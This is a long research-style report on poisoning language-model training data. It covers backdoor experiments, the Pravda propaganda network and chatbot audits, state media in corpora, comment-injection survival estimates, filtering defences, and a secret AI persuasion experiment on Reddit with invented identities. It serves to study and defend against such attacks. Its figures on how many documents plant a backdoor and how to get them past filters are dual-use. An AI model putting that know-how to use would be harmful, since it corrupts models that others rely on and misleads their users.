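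Souly and colleagues did not test changes to a model's general character either. The nearest result here comes from Clarke and colleagues, who fine-tuned a model on 600 poisoned examples containing outdated bird names. After they added 20,000 examples with modern names, the model adopted a nineteenth-century persona in 71.9% of its answers to prompts with the trigger, but rarely without it. The change of manner was broad, but it was still a backdoor and came from fine-tuning.

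For overall quality, the share does seem to matter. Halder, Dey and Pehlevan (2026), in *A Solvable Theory of Pre-training Data Poisoning*, compared the perplexity of poisoned and clean models on ordinary text. If ε is the poisoned share, the relative increase was approximately

Δ(ε) ≈ *C*ε<sup>*a*</sup>,

where *C* and *a* depend on the model's size and how long it has trained. In a simple theory, *a* would be exactly 2, because a small push away from a model's best settings raises its error by the square of the push. The fitted values were not whole numbers, which Halder and colleagues attribute to the large influence of rare examples in the data.

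If the formula holds across corpora of different sizes, the same planted documents do less damage in a larger one. If *a* is 1.5, for instance, making the corpus ten times larger would reduce the damage about thirtyfold. Making a model worse in general is therefore much harder for an outsider than planting a simple backdoor.

### From the experiment to the web

In these experiments, researchers put the poisoned text straight into the training data. An outsider would need to get 250 documents past the crawler, the extractor and the filters. At the inclusion probability that Graf and colleagues estimate for comments, about 0.13%, the outsider would have to try planting text on nearly 200,000 pages. The researchers attached no source labels, so the experiments do not show whether a trusted site's name would reduce the number of documents needed.

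The simplest backdoor, which uses gibberish, may also be the easiest to filter out. Zhang and colleagues expected that perplexity filters might catch gibberish, but that preferences and false claims planted in fluent English would pass most filters. Some developers now have a model rewrite web text before training on it. Graf and colleagues found that this removed the gibberish attack but preserved about two thirds of planted claims.

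Anthropic considers poisoning somewhat easier to defend against than to carry out, because attackers must commit to their text before the developer inspects the corpus and the finished model. It also argues that getting documents into the corpus is harder for attackers than producing enough of them. Hu and colleagues are less optimistic, since a filter may have to find nearly all of a very small number of documents. An imperfect filter could still work if the attacker planted only just enough documents, but an attacker who expected filtering would plant more. In Souly and colleagues' attack, removing 150 of the 250 documents would have left 100, which was too few to work at any model size they tested.

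Further training on clean text is another possible defence. It slowly weakened the German backdoor, and the rate varied with how the researchers had mixed in the poison. But the post-training results from Zhang and colleagues and from Hu and colleagues show that developers cannot count on ordinary later training to remove a backdoor.

Zhang and colleagues suggest that developers put harmless backdoors into their own large pretraining runs, in different amounts, and check which ones remain at the end. That would show how many documents it takes to plant a lasting backdoor in a commercial model, and would give developers known examples to test their detection methods on.

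## 2024 to 2026: Networks of sites written for crawlers

An outsider who wants hundreds of documents in a training corpus can register new domains cheaply and publish as much as they like on them. They don't need an old domain or another publication's name. The best-known case is the Pravda network, a large group of sites that copy and translate pro-Russian material. Researchers have estimated how much it publishes, tested whether chatbots repeat its claims and looked for its pages in Common Crawl. The chatbot tests got most of the attention, but they show little about training.

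### How the Pravda network came to light

The French agency VIGINUM published the first detailed account, *Portal Kombat* (2024), which traced 193 linked sites, starting from one aimed at French readers. The oldest dated from 2013 and carried local news for places in Russia and Ukraine, much of it about sport and festivals. After Russia invaded Ukraine in 2022, the operators added 41 sites, mostly for Russian speakers in Ukrainian towns. In June 2023 they launched five more, in English, French, German, Polish and Spanish, with *pravda* (Russian for "truth") in their addresses. These have no connection with the Russian news outlets of the same name, according to DFRLab's *Russia’s so-called “Pravda” network expands worldwide* (2025).

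Software copied all of the sites' content from posts on pro-Russian Telegram channels, articles by Russian news agencies and notices on official websites, then translated it for foreign readers. One French translation rendered the name of the foreign minister, Catherine Colonna, as "The Column". The five newest sites published 152,464 articles in less than three months, but averaged only about 31,000 visits each in November 2023.

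VIGINUM also searched Google and found that the French site did not appear among the first results for broad terms such as "France Ukraine", but ranked first for narrow queries about current events. The operators continued after the network was exposed, and within weeks EDMO's *Russian disinformation network Pravda grew bigger in the EU* (2024) reported that it had expanded across the European Union.

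### Who the sites were for

The American Sunlight Project, a US research group, argued in February 2025 that the sites were meant mainly for machines. Its report, *A Pro-Russia Content Network Foreshadows the Automated Future of Info Ops* (2025), found that the network had 97 distinct sites by then. Most were aimed at particular countries, and some at targets such as NATO or President Macron.

The group's estimate of 3.6 million articles a year became the best-known figure about the network. Its researchers picked ten sites at random, counted the articles each published in 48 hours, and scaled the average of 213 up to 97 sites and a full year. The estimate is rough because one Serbian-language site supplied more than half of the sampled articles. The true rate may well be higher, since the sample missed the site aimed at the United States, which published 3,474 articles in 48 hours, more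 than all ten sampled sites together. Axios' *Russian disinformation floods AI chatbots, study finds* (2025) gave 3.6 million as the number of articles published in 2024, but the figure is a yearly rate extrapolated from a few weeks in early 2025.

The figure also counts copies. For example, the researchers found identical English text on the sites for North Korea and Syria. The amount of distinct text in the network is therefore far smaller than the total. A pipeline like Olmo 3's would remove most identical copies but keep translations.

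The American Sunlight Project called the suspected tactic "LLM grooming". Its main evidence was that the Pravda sites served human readers poorly. They had no search function, their pages often failed to scroll, and pictures overlapped the text. The US site had 955 visits in December 2024, lasting 29 seconds on average. Half of the network's Telegram channels had eight subscribers or fewer. The group also noted that the sites first appeared in 2023, soon after ChatGPT's release.

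The timing is weak evidence, because the same operators had been running automated local news sites since 2013. The poor design suggests that they cared little about visitors, but it also fits other motives. DFRLab thought the sites also helped get round sanctions on Russian media. The American Sunlight Project itself offered two further explanations that could be true at the same time. The operators may have wanted to fill the web with their material so that other people would cite it, or to make claims more believable by repeating them in several places where readers would see them. A contractor whose client judged it by the number of articles might also have built similar sites.

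### Why the chatbot audits disagree

Three groups have tested how often chatbots repeat such claims, with very different results. NewsGuard, a company that tracks false news, found a rate of 33% (Sadeghi and Blachez, 2025, *A Well-funded Moscow-based Global ‘News’ Network has Infected Western Artificial Intelligence Tools*). Alyukov, Makhortykh and colleagues found 5% (2025, *LLMs grooming or data voids?*, *Harvard Kennedy School Misinformation Review*). The Global Disinformation Index, a non-profit that assesses news sites, found about 70% (2026, *Russia benefitting from Data Voids to influence LLMs*).

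| | Sadeghi and Blachez | Alyukov and colleagues | GDI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Published | March 2025 | October 2025, from tests in April | October 2026 |
| Models | Ten leading chatbots | ChatGPT-4o, Copilot, Gemini 2.5 Flash, Grok-2 | Claude Sonnet 5, Mistral Large |
| Answers | About 450, judging by the percentages | 416 | 128 from each model |
| Questions | 15 false claims that the network had spread | 13 questions: 5 from NewsGuard, 3 on well-known claims, 5 on obscure ones | Topics with little or no mainstream coverage |
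| What the rate counts | Answers that repeated the claim | Answers that confirmed the claim | Answers that repeated the claim, even with a warning |
| Rate | 33% | 5% | 70% and 71% |

The two 2025 audits shared some questions but worded them differently, so subject matter alone can't explain the gap. In one example reported by the Ukrainian technology site ITC.ua, NewsGuard asked why Zelensky had banned Truth Social, Donald Trump's social network. He had not banned it, and it had never been available in Ukraine. Alyukov and colleagues asked whether he had banned it, and told the chatbot to begin with yes or no, explain its answer and list its sources. A chatbot is less likely to accept a false claim if the user asks whether it is true.

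Alyukov and colleagues also criticized NewsGuard for not publishing its full list of prompts and for counting answers that flagged a claim as disinformation along with answers that endorsed it. The second criticism probably explains little of the gap. In NewsGuard's June 2024 audit, 181 of 570 answers repeated a false claim and only 29 of those included a disclaimer, according to Axios' *AI chatbots spread Russian propaganda*. Excluding those 29 would have lowered that audit's rate from 32% to 27%.

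The six weeks between the audits may also matter. NewsGuard's findings had been in the news, so developers had a chance to correct their chatbots before the second audit, and a web search could by then find articles debunking the claims.

NewsGuard's rate was also not far above the rate at which chatbots confirmed false claims in general. The German broadcaster DW describes a NewsGuard test from January 2025 that used ten false claims, not all of them pro-Russian, in seven languages. The chatbots confirmed the claims in slightly more than a quarter of 2,100 answers.

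### Gaps in reliable coverage

Alyukov and colleagues blamed data voids, subjects that reliable sources barely cover. Of the 416 chatbot answers they collected, 34 linked to a Pravda site, and 28 of those came from Copilot. Twenty of the 34 were responses to questions on obscure claims, such as one about thirteen Pentagon laboratories in Armenia, and fourteen were responses to NewsGuard's questions. None were responses to the three general questions, such as whether NATO forces fight in Ukraine. Only four of the 34 answers used the link to support a false claim, though about a third of the others presented Pravda as one side of a genuine disagreement.

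That account of when the links appear is convincing, and it matches what VIGINUM had seen in Google searches two years earlier. It is also more compatible with deliberate manipulation than the study's title implies. A network that copies everything will be most visible on subjects nobody else has written about, even if its operators were not looking for such gaps. Alyukov and colleagues reply that an operation aimed at gaps would concentrate on obscure subjects, which the Pravda network does not. This is a fair point about strategy, but a user who asks about the laboratories in Armenia gets the same answer whatever the operators intended.

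GDI chose all its questions from such gaps, so its 70% figure applies to questions where nearly every available page comes from one side. Estimating how often ordinary users receive Russian claims would also require knowing how often they ask about such subjects. One question was whether Russia had captured the Ukrainian village of Volnoye. Claude attributed the claim to Russia's defence ministry and added that it had found no independent confirmation. By GDI's definition, this counts as repeating the claim, although a careful journalist might have written much the same.

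GDI also reports that, among answers repeating the claim, 28% of Claude's and 48% of Mistral's presented it as true, or about 20% and 34% of all their answers. This measure is closer to what Alyukov and colleagues counted. The rates are still high, and Mistral's answers were inconsistent. Of its eight answers about Volnoye, some stated that Russia had taken the village and at least one stated that there was no evidence of this.

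### What the audits can't show about training

No audit showed that a model had learned anything from the Pravda network during training. Seven of the ten chatbots in NewsGuard's audit cited Pravda sites directly, which suggests they found the sites through web search. Some of the claims dated from February 2025, a month before NewsGuard reported its results, too recent for any model to have learned them in pretraining. Sadeghi and Blachez themselves wrote that the network was infiltrating chatbots' "retrieved data".

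Low citation rates do not rule out an effect through training either, because a claim learned in pretraining comes with no link. In the study by Alyukov and colleagues, Gemini gave 14 of the 21 answers that supported false claims but never linked to a Pravda site. It may have found the claims on other pages, learned them in training or repeated them from the question. An answer without links may also draw on a web search, since GDI found that Claude searched the web in two ways, only one of which produced citations.

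Testing models without search avoids this problem. *Friend or Foe?* (Kamińska and Klynina, 2026) compared four open models, all built on Google's Gemma 3, on ten disputed subjects such as Crimea and the killings at Bucha. When the questions were in Russian, the Russian-oriented model rejected Russian narratives most strongly, and a model adapted for Ukrainian users resisted them least. Kamińska and Klynina attribute the differences mainly to the mix of training text, the languages covered and the form of the questions. The models' answers must reflect what they learned, but the answers alone cannot show which sites it came from.

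### Pravda pages in Common Crawl

DFRLab's *Pravda in the pipeline* (2026) provides more direct evidence, because its researchers searched Common Crawl itself. The archive held 37 articles from the network's main English site in November 2024 and about 40,000 a year later. The site gives crawlers a list of its pages, and the researchers suspected that Common Crawl had also begun to treat the domain as more valuable.

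Forty thousand pages are less than 0.002% of the 2.2 billion in one monthly archive. Olmo 3's pipeline, at its average rate, would keep about 500 of them, and probably fewer because of the machine translation and copying. Olmo 3 itself could have learned almost nothing from this site, because its web text stops in December 2024.

DFRLab concluded that training data had "already been compromised", and cited the study in which 250 documents were enough to plant a backdoor. But that backdoor made models produce gibberish. The result doesn't show whether a few hundred propaganda articles would change how a model describes the war, since a great deal of other text also covers it.

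The researchers tested whether a model had learned older propaganda by giving it the opening of an article and checking whether it continued with the original wording. They could not test Pravda articles this way because they needed a large model without chatbot training, and the one they used, Meta's Llama 3.1 405B Base, had learned from text up to December 2023, before most of those articles existed.

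The model reproduced almost word for word a January 2023 article by RT, the Russian state broadcaster, about supposed American biological laboratories in Ukraine. Common Crawl had saved the article at least 17 times that year. The model could not do the same with pages from Reliable Russian News, a site in the Doppelganger campaign, although Common Crawl had saved nearly 10,000 of them.

If a model continues a long passage exactly, that is good evidence that it trained on the text. Failing to do so is much weaker evidence that it did not, because models seldom memorise text they have seen only once or twice. Other sites may have copied the RT article more often than they copied the Doppelganger articles.

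DFRLab also checked Glassbridge, a group of Chinese public relations firms whose sites distribute state media under other names. Common Crawl had saved many of their pages without the articles, because the sites load article text with a script in the reader's browser and Common Crawl's crawler does not run scripts. It did save the text of press releases on the same sites. Llama reproduced one of these almost exactly, a release from the Chinese state broadcaster CGTN promoting a documentary about the Iraq War. The release had also gone out through PR Newswire, a commercial service that distributes announcements to many outlets, so the model may have learned it elsewhere.

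### State media under their own names

Training corpora contain far more text that governments published under the names of their official outlets. In *The World as Viewed by 136 Countries*, Li, Haider and colleagues (2026) searched FineWeb, a large open corpus built from Common Crawl, for the web addresses of known state media. They found 118 million articles in 114 languages, or 58 million after removing repeats between crawls. The English part included 8.26 million pages from Russian outlets, about two hundred times the number of English Pravda pages in Common Crawl, even though FineWeb's curators had already filtered the text. The comparison is rough because the larger figure covers twelve years and includes repeats.

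The researchers divided the state media outlets into those with independent editors, such as the BBC, and those under government control. The controlled outlets' share of English state media pages rose from 39% in 2013 to 93% in 2025. Over the same period, state media of both kinds fell from 0.36% of all English pages to 0.19%. Multiplying the two figures for each year shows that controlled outlets grew only from about 0.14% of all English pages to 0.18%. Their share of state media pages rose sharply at the end mainly because independent outlets began to block crawlers in 2024, while most controlled outlets did not.

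Some of the change also comes from the labels. Li and colleagues applied each outlet's 2025 classification to every year, and the agency that runs Voice of America had just moved from independent to controlled. With the 2022 classifications, the share still rises from 33% to 82%.

State media supply a larger share of pages in languages with little web text. In FineWeb's multilingual version, they account for 17.8% of Uyghur pages and 7.8% of Belarusian pages, compared with 1.0% of Russian pages and 0.2% of Chinese pages. Removing every state-controlled outlet would eliminate about a tenth of the Uyghur text.

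These pages carry accurate source labels, so a curator can at least find them. The search would have missed sites that hide their connection to a government, as well as state media articles reprinted elsewhere.

### Government scripts on other sites

Reprinted text may be the larger problem. In *State media control influences large language models*, Waight, Yang and colleagues (2026) searched the Chinese part of CulturaX, an open corpus derived from Common Crawl, for the wording of Chinese state media instead of its web addresses. They looked for documents that shared long passages with about 530,000 newspaper articles that earlier research had traced to central government scripts, or with another 199,000 articles from an app that teaches the ideas of Xi Jinping.

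About 3.1 million documents matched, which was 1.64% of the Chinese text and 41 times the number of documents from Chinese Wikipedia. Among documents that mentioned political leaders or institutions, the share that matched ranged from about 3% to 24%, depending on the name. Only 12% of the matching documents came from a known government or news site, so a filter based on such addresses would have missed most of them. The source labels on the rest may be correct, but they do not show that a government wrote the text. A byline in a commercial newspaper that had printed a script would not show this either.

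Waight and colleagues further pretrained Llama 2, which had been trained on little Chinese text, on different kinds of Chinese text. After training on 6,400 scripted articles, the model gave answers in Chinese that were more favourable to the Chinese government than the original model's almost 80% of the time. Ordinary web text and unscripted state media had the same effect, but more weakly. The original model answered yes when asked whether China is an autocracy, while the model trained on scripted articles answered no and used the term "people's democracy".

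This is the best available evidence that ordinary propaganda, without any trigger phrase, can change a model's answers through training. However, the extra training used only the scripts, so the experiment does not show how many would be needed in a full corpus. Commercial models could complete between 3% and 10% of distinctive phrases from Chinese state media, which suggests they had trained on some of that material. Waight and colleagues think the influence has so far been unintentional. The scripts were written for Chinese newspaper readers and reached the models because so many sites had copied them.

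### Filtering by address and by topic

*TildeOpen LLM* (Bergmanis, Kronis and colleagues, 2026) describes how Tilde, a Latvian company, removed this kind of material when building a model for 34 European languages. The paper cites DFRLab's work on the Pravda network as a reason for filtering. Tilde first dropped pages from blocklisted domains, with help from the Latvian media regulator's list of banned sites, but still found anti-Ukrainian propaganda in the remaining Russian text.

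They then used a statistical method to sort the Russian documents into 200 groups by shared words, and deleted the groups whose typical words concerned geopolitics, history, war or LGBT people. This removed about 5% of the Russian documents. These probably included a lot of propaganda copied onto sites missing from the blocklists, but also independent journalism and ordinary history. The topic filter did not apply to other languages, so only the blocklists could exclude a Russian article translated into Latvian or German. Bergmanis and colleagues evaluated the model on five benchmarks of grammar, reading and general knowledge, none of which measured whether the filtering changed its answers about the war.

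Blocklists have a similar weakness in retrieval. GDI gave Claude a list of 191 sites to exclude and compared 34 answers with and without it. The listed sites appeared in the search results in 30 cases without the list and in one case with it. Yet the number of answers that agreed with the false claim barely differed, at 10 in one condition and 13 in the other. The sample is small, but the likely reason is that other sites carried the same claims.

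A curator could instead look for the text itself, as Waight and colleagues did. The Pravda network copies from a limited number of news agencies and Telegram channels, so a curator who collected those sources could search for matching passages on any site. Finding translated articles would require comparing meaning across languages, which is slower and less accurate.

### Planned encyclopedias and think tanks

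The claim that the Pravda sites were built for language models is mostly inference. Sadeghi and Blachez quoted John Mark Dougan, an American propagandist in Moscow, who told a conference of Russian officials that spreading Russian narratives could "actually change worldwide AI". But Dougan is known for a different network, of 167 sites with names such as the "Boston Times".

Leaked files from the Social Design Agency, one of the organisations behind the Doppelganger copies of newspapers, are better evidence of intent. Baker and Bengani (2026), in *Russia's wiki warfare tries to distort reality, documents show*, examined 73 of these files, dated May 2023 to April 2026, for Bloomberg. The files describe plans for news outlets, false think tanks and reference sites modelled on Wikipedia, which were meant to influence search engines and chatbots.

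One proposal, dated two months before Armenia's June 2026 election, was for a copy of Wikipedia with invented crimes added to a leading politician's page. Its operators would track which pages attracted the most readers and insert their own material there. According to another document, the agency had created 200,000 pages for Germany. The document set monthly targets to edit 100 articles and use them to "train" six AI platforms. The agency cannot train other companies' models, so "train" presumably means publishing text in the hope that the platforms would find it.

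The files appear to be genuine. Baker and Bengani used old internet records to confirm that the 42 websites visible in the agency's screenshots had existed, almost all at one IP address in Russia. They also found three Wikipedia-style sites for Armenia, which the hosting company had recently suspended. It is unclear whether the plans worked. An agency has reasons to exaggerate its reach to the officials who pay for it, and nobody has reported finding the German pages in a training corpus.

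Another such project involved the Israeli government. The Columbia Journalism Review's *Is My Chatbot Poisoned by Disinformation?*, a column from October 2026, draws on reports by *The Guardian* and Responsible Statecraft about a website for a supposed American think tank. An advertising firm created the site after receiving nearly a million dollars from the Israeli government through subcontracts. The site published about a hundred reports in nine days, 73 of them within two days and without bylines. The column warns that such text becomes part of models' training data. That could happen, but the evidence so far covers only the site's purpose and output.

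### What a new domain lacks

The Pravda sites use fewer false bylines and source names than one might expect. VIGINUM found that they named the original source, often a Telegram channel, at the foot of each article. A text extractor might remove that line along with the menus, leaving a translated Russian news agency report labelled only with the Pravda site's name.

A new domain has no inherited trust, and Common Crawl holds no captures of it from before its registration. An article dated 2021 on a domain first registered in 2023 must have a false date or have come from somewhere else. But the owner can build some trust over time. In December 2023, a user of the French Wikipedia cited two Pravda articles in an entry about military operations in the Red Sea, and operators of other sites may trust a source more once Wikipedia links to it.

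In 2024 the Pravda operators moved their sites to subdomains of a single domain. Registration records no longer show when each site began, as the American Sunlight Project noted, so researchers have to look for early copies in web archives. But the move also lets a curator block most of the network with one blocklist entry. The 42 sites in the Social Design Agency's screenshots used separate domains, which are harder to connect. A crawl record can include the server's IP address, which would have linked most of those sites. But unrelated websites often share a server, so a curator would have to check what the sites publish before removing them.

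## 2025 to 2026: Forum posts and comment sections

The operators of the Pravda network had to register domains and wait for crawlers to find them. Someone who comments under a newspaper article uses a page that crawlers already visit and benefits from the newspaper's reputation. But the comment can only be a few sentences long, and the newspaper may delete it.

Most poisoning experiments put the text directly into the training data. Graf and colleagues instead inserted comments into stored web pages from Common Crawl and ran the altered pages through the main filters behind Olmo 3's web text. This let them estimate how much of what a stranger writes on other people's pages would remain after filtering.

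### From comment box to corpus

Their method, HalfLife, splits the inclusion probability into three factors:

P(include) = P(injectable) × P(captured) × P(not filtered).

The three factors are the chances that a page has somewhere to comment, that the comment survives text extraction, and that the page then passes the filters. Each factor is calculated only over pages that passed the previous step, so their product is the chance that a page picked at random from the crawl passes all three.

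The researchers scanned 181,857 pages from Common Crawl's December 2025 archive and found comment systems on 3.4% of them. They then replaced existing comments with planted questions and answers averaging 37.5 words. The table applies their rates to a million crawled pages.

| Stage | Share that passes | Pages left |
|---|---|---|
| The page has a comment system | 3.4% | 34,000 |
| The comment survives text extraction | 71.9% | about 24,400 |
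| The page passes the rules on length, repetition, symbols and blocklisted addresses | 28.8% | about 7,000 |
| The page counts as English | 40.4% | about 2,800 |
| The page scores high enough for quality | 47.1% | about 1,300 |

The last three rates multiply to 5.5%, so the whole calculation is 0.034 × 0.719 × 0.055, or about 0.13%. The introduction gives 0.15%, which doesn't match the paper's stage figures.

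These filters were not designed to detect poison, and there is little sign that they did. Pages passed the filters 7.2% of the time with their original comments and 5.5% of the time with planted ones, a difference that Graf and colleagues did not consider significant. Most pages that failed the English test were presumably in other languages. Removing duplicate documents had no effect.

Graf and colleagues compare their estimate that comments could affect 0.13% of crawled pages with Wikipedia's 0.067% share of the documents in Dolma 3, the collection of text behind Olmo 3. The two figures aren't directly comparable, because the first is a share of crawled pages and the second is a share of finished documents. Reaching 0.13% would also require trying every page in the crawl, which nobody could do. The comparison is more useful for showing how little of a modern corpus Wikipedia's volunteers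 protect. The rest of the web has no common group of editors watching for bad changes.

### How many comments an attacker would need

At an inclusion probability of 0.13%, an attacker who wanted 250 comments in a corpus would have to try roughly 190,000 pages. Because 96.6% of those pages have nowhere to comment, the attacker would post a little over 6,000 comments.

Posting 250 comments might not be enough to plant the gibberish backdoor that Souly and colleagues planted with 250 documents, because a 37.5-word comment has about 50 tokens and those documents were far longer. If the amount of text matters as well as the number of documents, an attacker would need about 8,400 surviving comments to match the 420,000 tokens in that study, and would have to try more than six million pages to get them. Nobody appears to have tested whether 250 texts as short as a comment can plant a backdoor.

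The estimate is also probably too high because a website's spam filter or moderator might block a planted comment. Graf and colleagues did not post on real sites, because that could have harmed the people who use them. Instead, they swapped comments inside stored pages, and the comments they replaced had already got past any filter or moderator. They checked the technical steps by posting to their own installation of WordPress, a common program for running websites, and the comment appeared in both the page and the extracted text.

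In a separate count of 372,883 pages with comment systems, fewer than a quarter had a form that accepted comments without an account. The counts in the two samples are inconsistent, so this share can't be multiplied by the 3.4%, but many of the pages in the main estimate probably require at least registration. A comment also has to be online when the crawler visits, and Common Crawl seldom returns to pages that rarely change.

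### Advertisements, rewording and paraphrase

Advertisers also put text on other people's pages, so Graf and colleagues ran the same analysis on automated advertising. They found more than a million advertising slots on 330,567 stored pages, none of which contained a text advertisement. A script fills each slot when a reader opens the page, but Common Crawl's crawler doesn't run scripts, so it stores the slots empty.

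A crawler that runs scripts would not have helped the advertiser much. When the researchers loaded 10,000 pages with scripts running, most ad slots filled with a separate embedded page whose text stayed out of the main page. About 5.6% of the slots added text to the main page, but this was Google's automatic topic suggestions and stray computer code, none of it written by advertisers. The result applies to ads that networks place automatically. Graf and colleagues left out sponsored articles, which a publisher approves and prints like any other text.

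They also tested whether repeated attempts would get more false claims past the filters. A language model drafted comments containing such claims, received the filters' results and tried again over several rounds. Survival did not rise significantly. This is only partly reassuring, because the likely reason is that the results depended mostly on the rest of the page, which the commenter can't rewrite.

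Paraphrasing web text by machine before training removed some kinds of poison. Graf and colleagues had a model rewrite pages that had already passed the filters. Random characters survived in 1.2% of the documents, word-for-word repetition in 1.0%, and claims that one company was better than another in 65.3%. In examples meant to make a model comply with harmful requests, the harmful content survived in 70% of documents but the trigger phrase in only 6.7%. Paraphrasing therefore looks like a useful defence against backdoors that depend on an odd string, but a poor one against ordinary lies, because a faithful paraphrase keeps the false statements.

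### What comment-style text did to trained models

Graf and colleagues then trained models on controlled amounts of comment-style text. The five models had 65 million to 1.3 billion parameters, and each was trained on about 40 tokens per parameter. The planted text favoured one company over a rival, such as Citroen over Renault. To measure the effect, the researchers checked how often a model assigned a higher probability to new statements favouring Citroen than to the same statements with the names swapped. A model with no preference would do so about half the time.

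Without poison, the largest model preferred the favoured company in 52.5% of cases. When poison made up 0.1% of its training tokens, this rose 19.0 points to 71.5%. After instruction tuning on clean examples, the rise was only 2.6 points. The test used 20 statements for each of three pairs of companies, so 2.6 points amounts to one or two statements.

Larger models lost more of the preference in tuning. The smallest kept about 40% of the original effect, and the two largest kept less than 15%. The format of the text also mattered. The text behind the 19.0-point rise was formatted as an exchange between a user and an assistant, which would look strange under a news article and be easy to filter out. Plain sentences without speaker labels had nearly the same effect at first, but after tuning they had none in the largest model. Real comments most resemble these plain sentences, so the evidence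 that comments could change a finished chatbot's opinions is weak. Still, 1.3 billion parameters is very small by current standards, and the researchers tried only one tuning recipe.

The runs also hint that the amount of planted text may matter more for opinions than its share of the training data, a question the experiments on medical misinformation left open. The smallest model was trained on about 2.6 billion tokens, so 0.01% poison was about 260,000 tokens, and the preference rose by 9.5 points. For the model with 709 million parameters, a share ten times lower, 0.001%, was about 284,000 tokens, and the preference rose by 11.1 points.

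Another pair of runs fits less well. About 600,000 poisoned tokens moved the 150-million-parameter model by 16.0 points, while about 520,000 moved the largest model by 11.2. The models differed in both size and training data, so neither comparison isolates a single cause. Few ordinary web pages are likely to argue about whether Citroen makes better cars than Renault, and planting a claim that many pages contradict might have a different effect.

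### A stranger's words under the host's name

A curation pipeline usually treats a page as one document and measures its overall length, symbols and quality, which a short comment under a long article barely changes. In one test, a page with a planted comment claiming that gravity does not exist in Australia scored nearly 300 times the minimum for its topic.

The labels also apply to the whole page, including any comments. Suppose a local newspaper published an article in 2012 under a reporter's byline, and a stranger added a comment in 2026. The crawler correctly records the newspaper's web address and when it visited. The extractor finds the reporter's name and the 2012 date in the page's header. If the curator stores one source, author and date for each document, the stranger's comment is labeled with the newspaper's name, the reporter's name and a date ten years before ChatGPT's release.

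The newspaper's labels are correct for the article. The commenter forged nothing and only chose the page. In the test on the researchers' own WordPress site, the extracted text kept the commenter's account name just above the comment, so a person reading the document could tell who wrote what. But a program that sorts documents by author would identify only the reporter.

A wrong date matters most to a curator looking for writing from before chatbots became common. They might accept the 2012 article because of its displayed date and collect the 2026 comment with it. If a developer also puts the site's domain name before each document, as Gao and colleagues did, the model learns the comment as an example of how that newspaper writes.

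### Invented people on Reddit

Each post on a forum has its own label. Reddit, a large collection of forums called subreddits, records which account wrote a post and when. These labels are hard for outsiders to fake, but they do not establish who is behind the account. According to Novaknown's *Reddit Sells 'Human Conversation' It Doesn't Check Is Human* (2026), Reddit asks for proof that a person runs an account only when it already suspects a bot.

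Forum text can reach a model without a crawler. OpenAI has an agreement to train on Reddit's content, which Retraction Watch noted in *Experiment using AI-generated posts on Reddit draws fire for ethics concerns* (2025), a report on an unusually well-documented case of false identities.

Between November 2024 and March 2025, researchers at the University of Zurich secretly posted machine-written comments in r/changemyview to test whether a language model could change people's minds. Users of the subreddit ask others to argue against their opinions. One account posed as a survivor of statutory rape, another as a Black man critical of Black Lives Matter, and a third as a domestic violence shelter worker. 404 Media's *Researchers Secretly Ran a Massive, Unauthorized AI Persuasion Experiment on Reddit Users* quoted all three and reported more than 1,700 comments in total.

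The moderators later released an archive of the comments. Jaidka and Ahmed (2026), in *How Far Did They Go?*, analysed 1,532 of them from 33 accounts and found that 657 (42.9%) claimed an identity in the first person. They classified the comments with a language model and checked a sample of 100 by hand. The claims covered professions and nationalities as well as traumas, and all of them were false because a program wrote every comment.

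The fraud was hard to detect from outside. The researchers told the moderators about the experiment on 17 March 2025, after it had ended, and the moderators told their users on 26 April. Reddit said it had not known about the experiment, according to 404 Media's *Reddit Issuing 'Formal Legal Demands' Against Researchers Who Conducted Secret AI Experiment*. Users of r/changemyview award a "delta" to a comment that changes their view, and the publicly reported totals for the researchers' accounts ranged from 6 to 12 each. A curator who selected comments with deltas, reasonably expecting them to be better arguments, would have collected some that were written under invented identities.

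The experiment was about persuading humans, and nobody has reported looking for the comments in a training corpus. They would make a good test, because researchers know exactly which texts are false and when they appeared. They would also be easy to remove from a corpus that kept account names, because Reddit suspended the accounts and the moderators listed them. If an extractor had reduced each discussion to plain text without account names, a curator would have to search for the comments' wording.

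Companies have a commercial reason to do something similar. Bloomberg's *Reddit Is Cracking Down on AI Marketing Slop With Its Own AI* (2026) reported that Reddit is among the sources chatbots cite most. Koebler (2026), in *Companies Are Using Reddit to Manipulate ChatGPT and Google AI Search*, described peptide sellers spamming a biohacking subreddit to influence chatbots and AI search. Novaknown adds that a company can buy an old account and write as a satisfied customer. The account keeps its history under the new owner, much as a lapsed domain does, and the platform's record of the account name stays correct. These campaigns target retrieval. Any effect on training would be a by-product, and none of the reports measures it.

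### A forum for false news

Members of the subreddit r/poisonai post invented news in the hope that AI companies will collect it for their models. The subreddit appeared in January 2026 and had about 45,000 subscribers by the summer, according to the Tom's Guide article *DuckDuckGo's AI falsely claimed Donald Trump died of rabies*. One member posted that US regulators had classed vanilla soy lattes as three-bean soup.

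Its best-known success came in June 2026, when AI-written answers on the search engine DuckDuckGo began to falsely report that President Trump and Vice President JD Vance had died. Members had been circulating a story that Vance had died of rabies after infecting Trump. In *DuckDuckGo, Unable to Resist the Pull of AI, Mistakenly Claims Trump Died*, Dellinger (2026) attributed the error partly to the activists and partly to the AI's poor handling of its sources. The AI Incident Database's *Incident 1644* records that the answer cited a false article labelled WKNA49 and an unrelated ABC News report. DuckDuckGo said someone had "deliberately tricked" its system, and fixed the answer.

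AdNews' *Poison groups are ‘lobotomising’ AI systems* (2026) said that DuckDuckGo's model had absorbed the story. It is much more likely that the model retrieved it. The story gave 7 June 2026 as the date of Trump's death, and the answer was in the news by 25 June, far too soon for anyone to have trained a model on the story. The citations also suggest retrieval. This lie would also be harder to plant through training, because a corpus that included the posts would include many later pages on which Trump is alive.

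Reddit told AdNews that it had taken no action against r/poisonai because the forum is "clearly satire". That is true for a person who sees the forum's name, but a post written like a news report loses its main warning when the name is removed. The crawl record includes the address of every post, which contains "poisonai", so a curator can exclude the whole forum with one rule. That rule won't catch copies elsewhere, and the page that DuckDuckGo cited was apparently one of them.

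### Pages that only crawlers see

In *Anti-AI in the Wild*, Zhang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) studied another campaign, Poison Fountain, which generates text and code with deliberate mistakes. Website owners who oppose AI can serve this material to crawlers. One sample is a fluent sports report about a game played by the Fort Worth Astros, a baseball team that does not exist. The researchers checked 322 samples by hand and found at least one error in 68% of them.

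The crawler's labels are again accurate but misleading. The crawler requested that address at that time, and the site's owner agreed to what it received, but the text came from somebody else's service and the site's human readers never saw it. In comment sections, by contrast, the site's owner may not want the text there at all.

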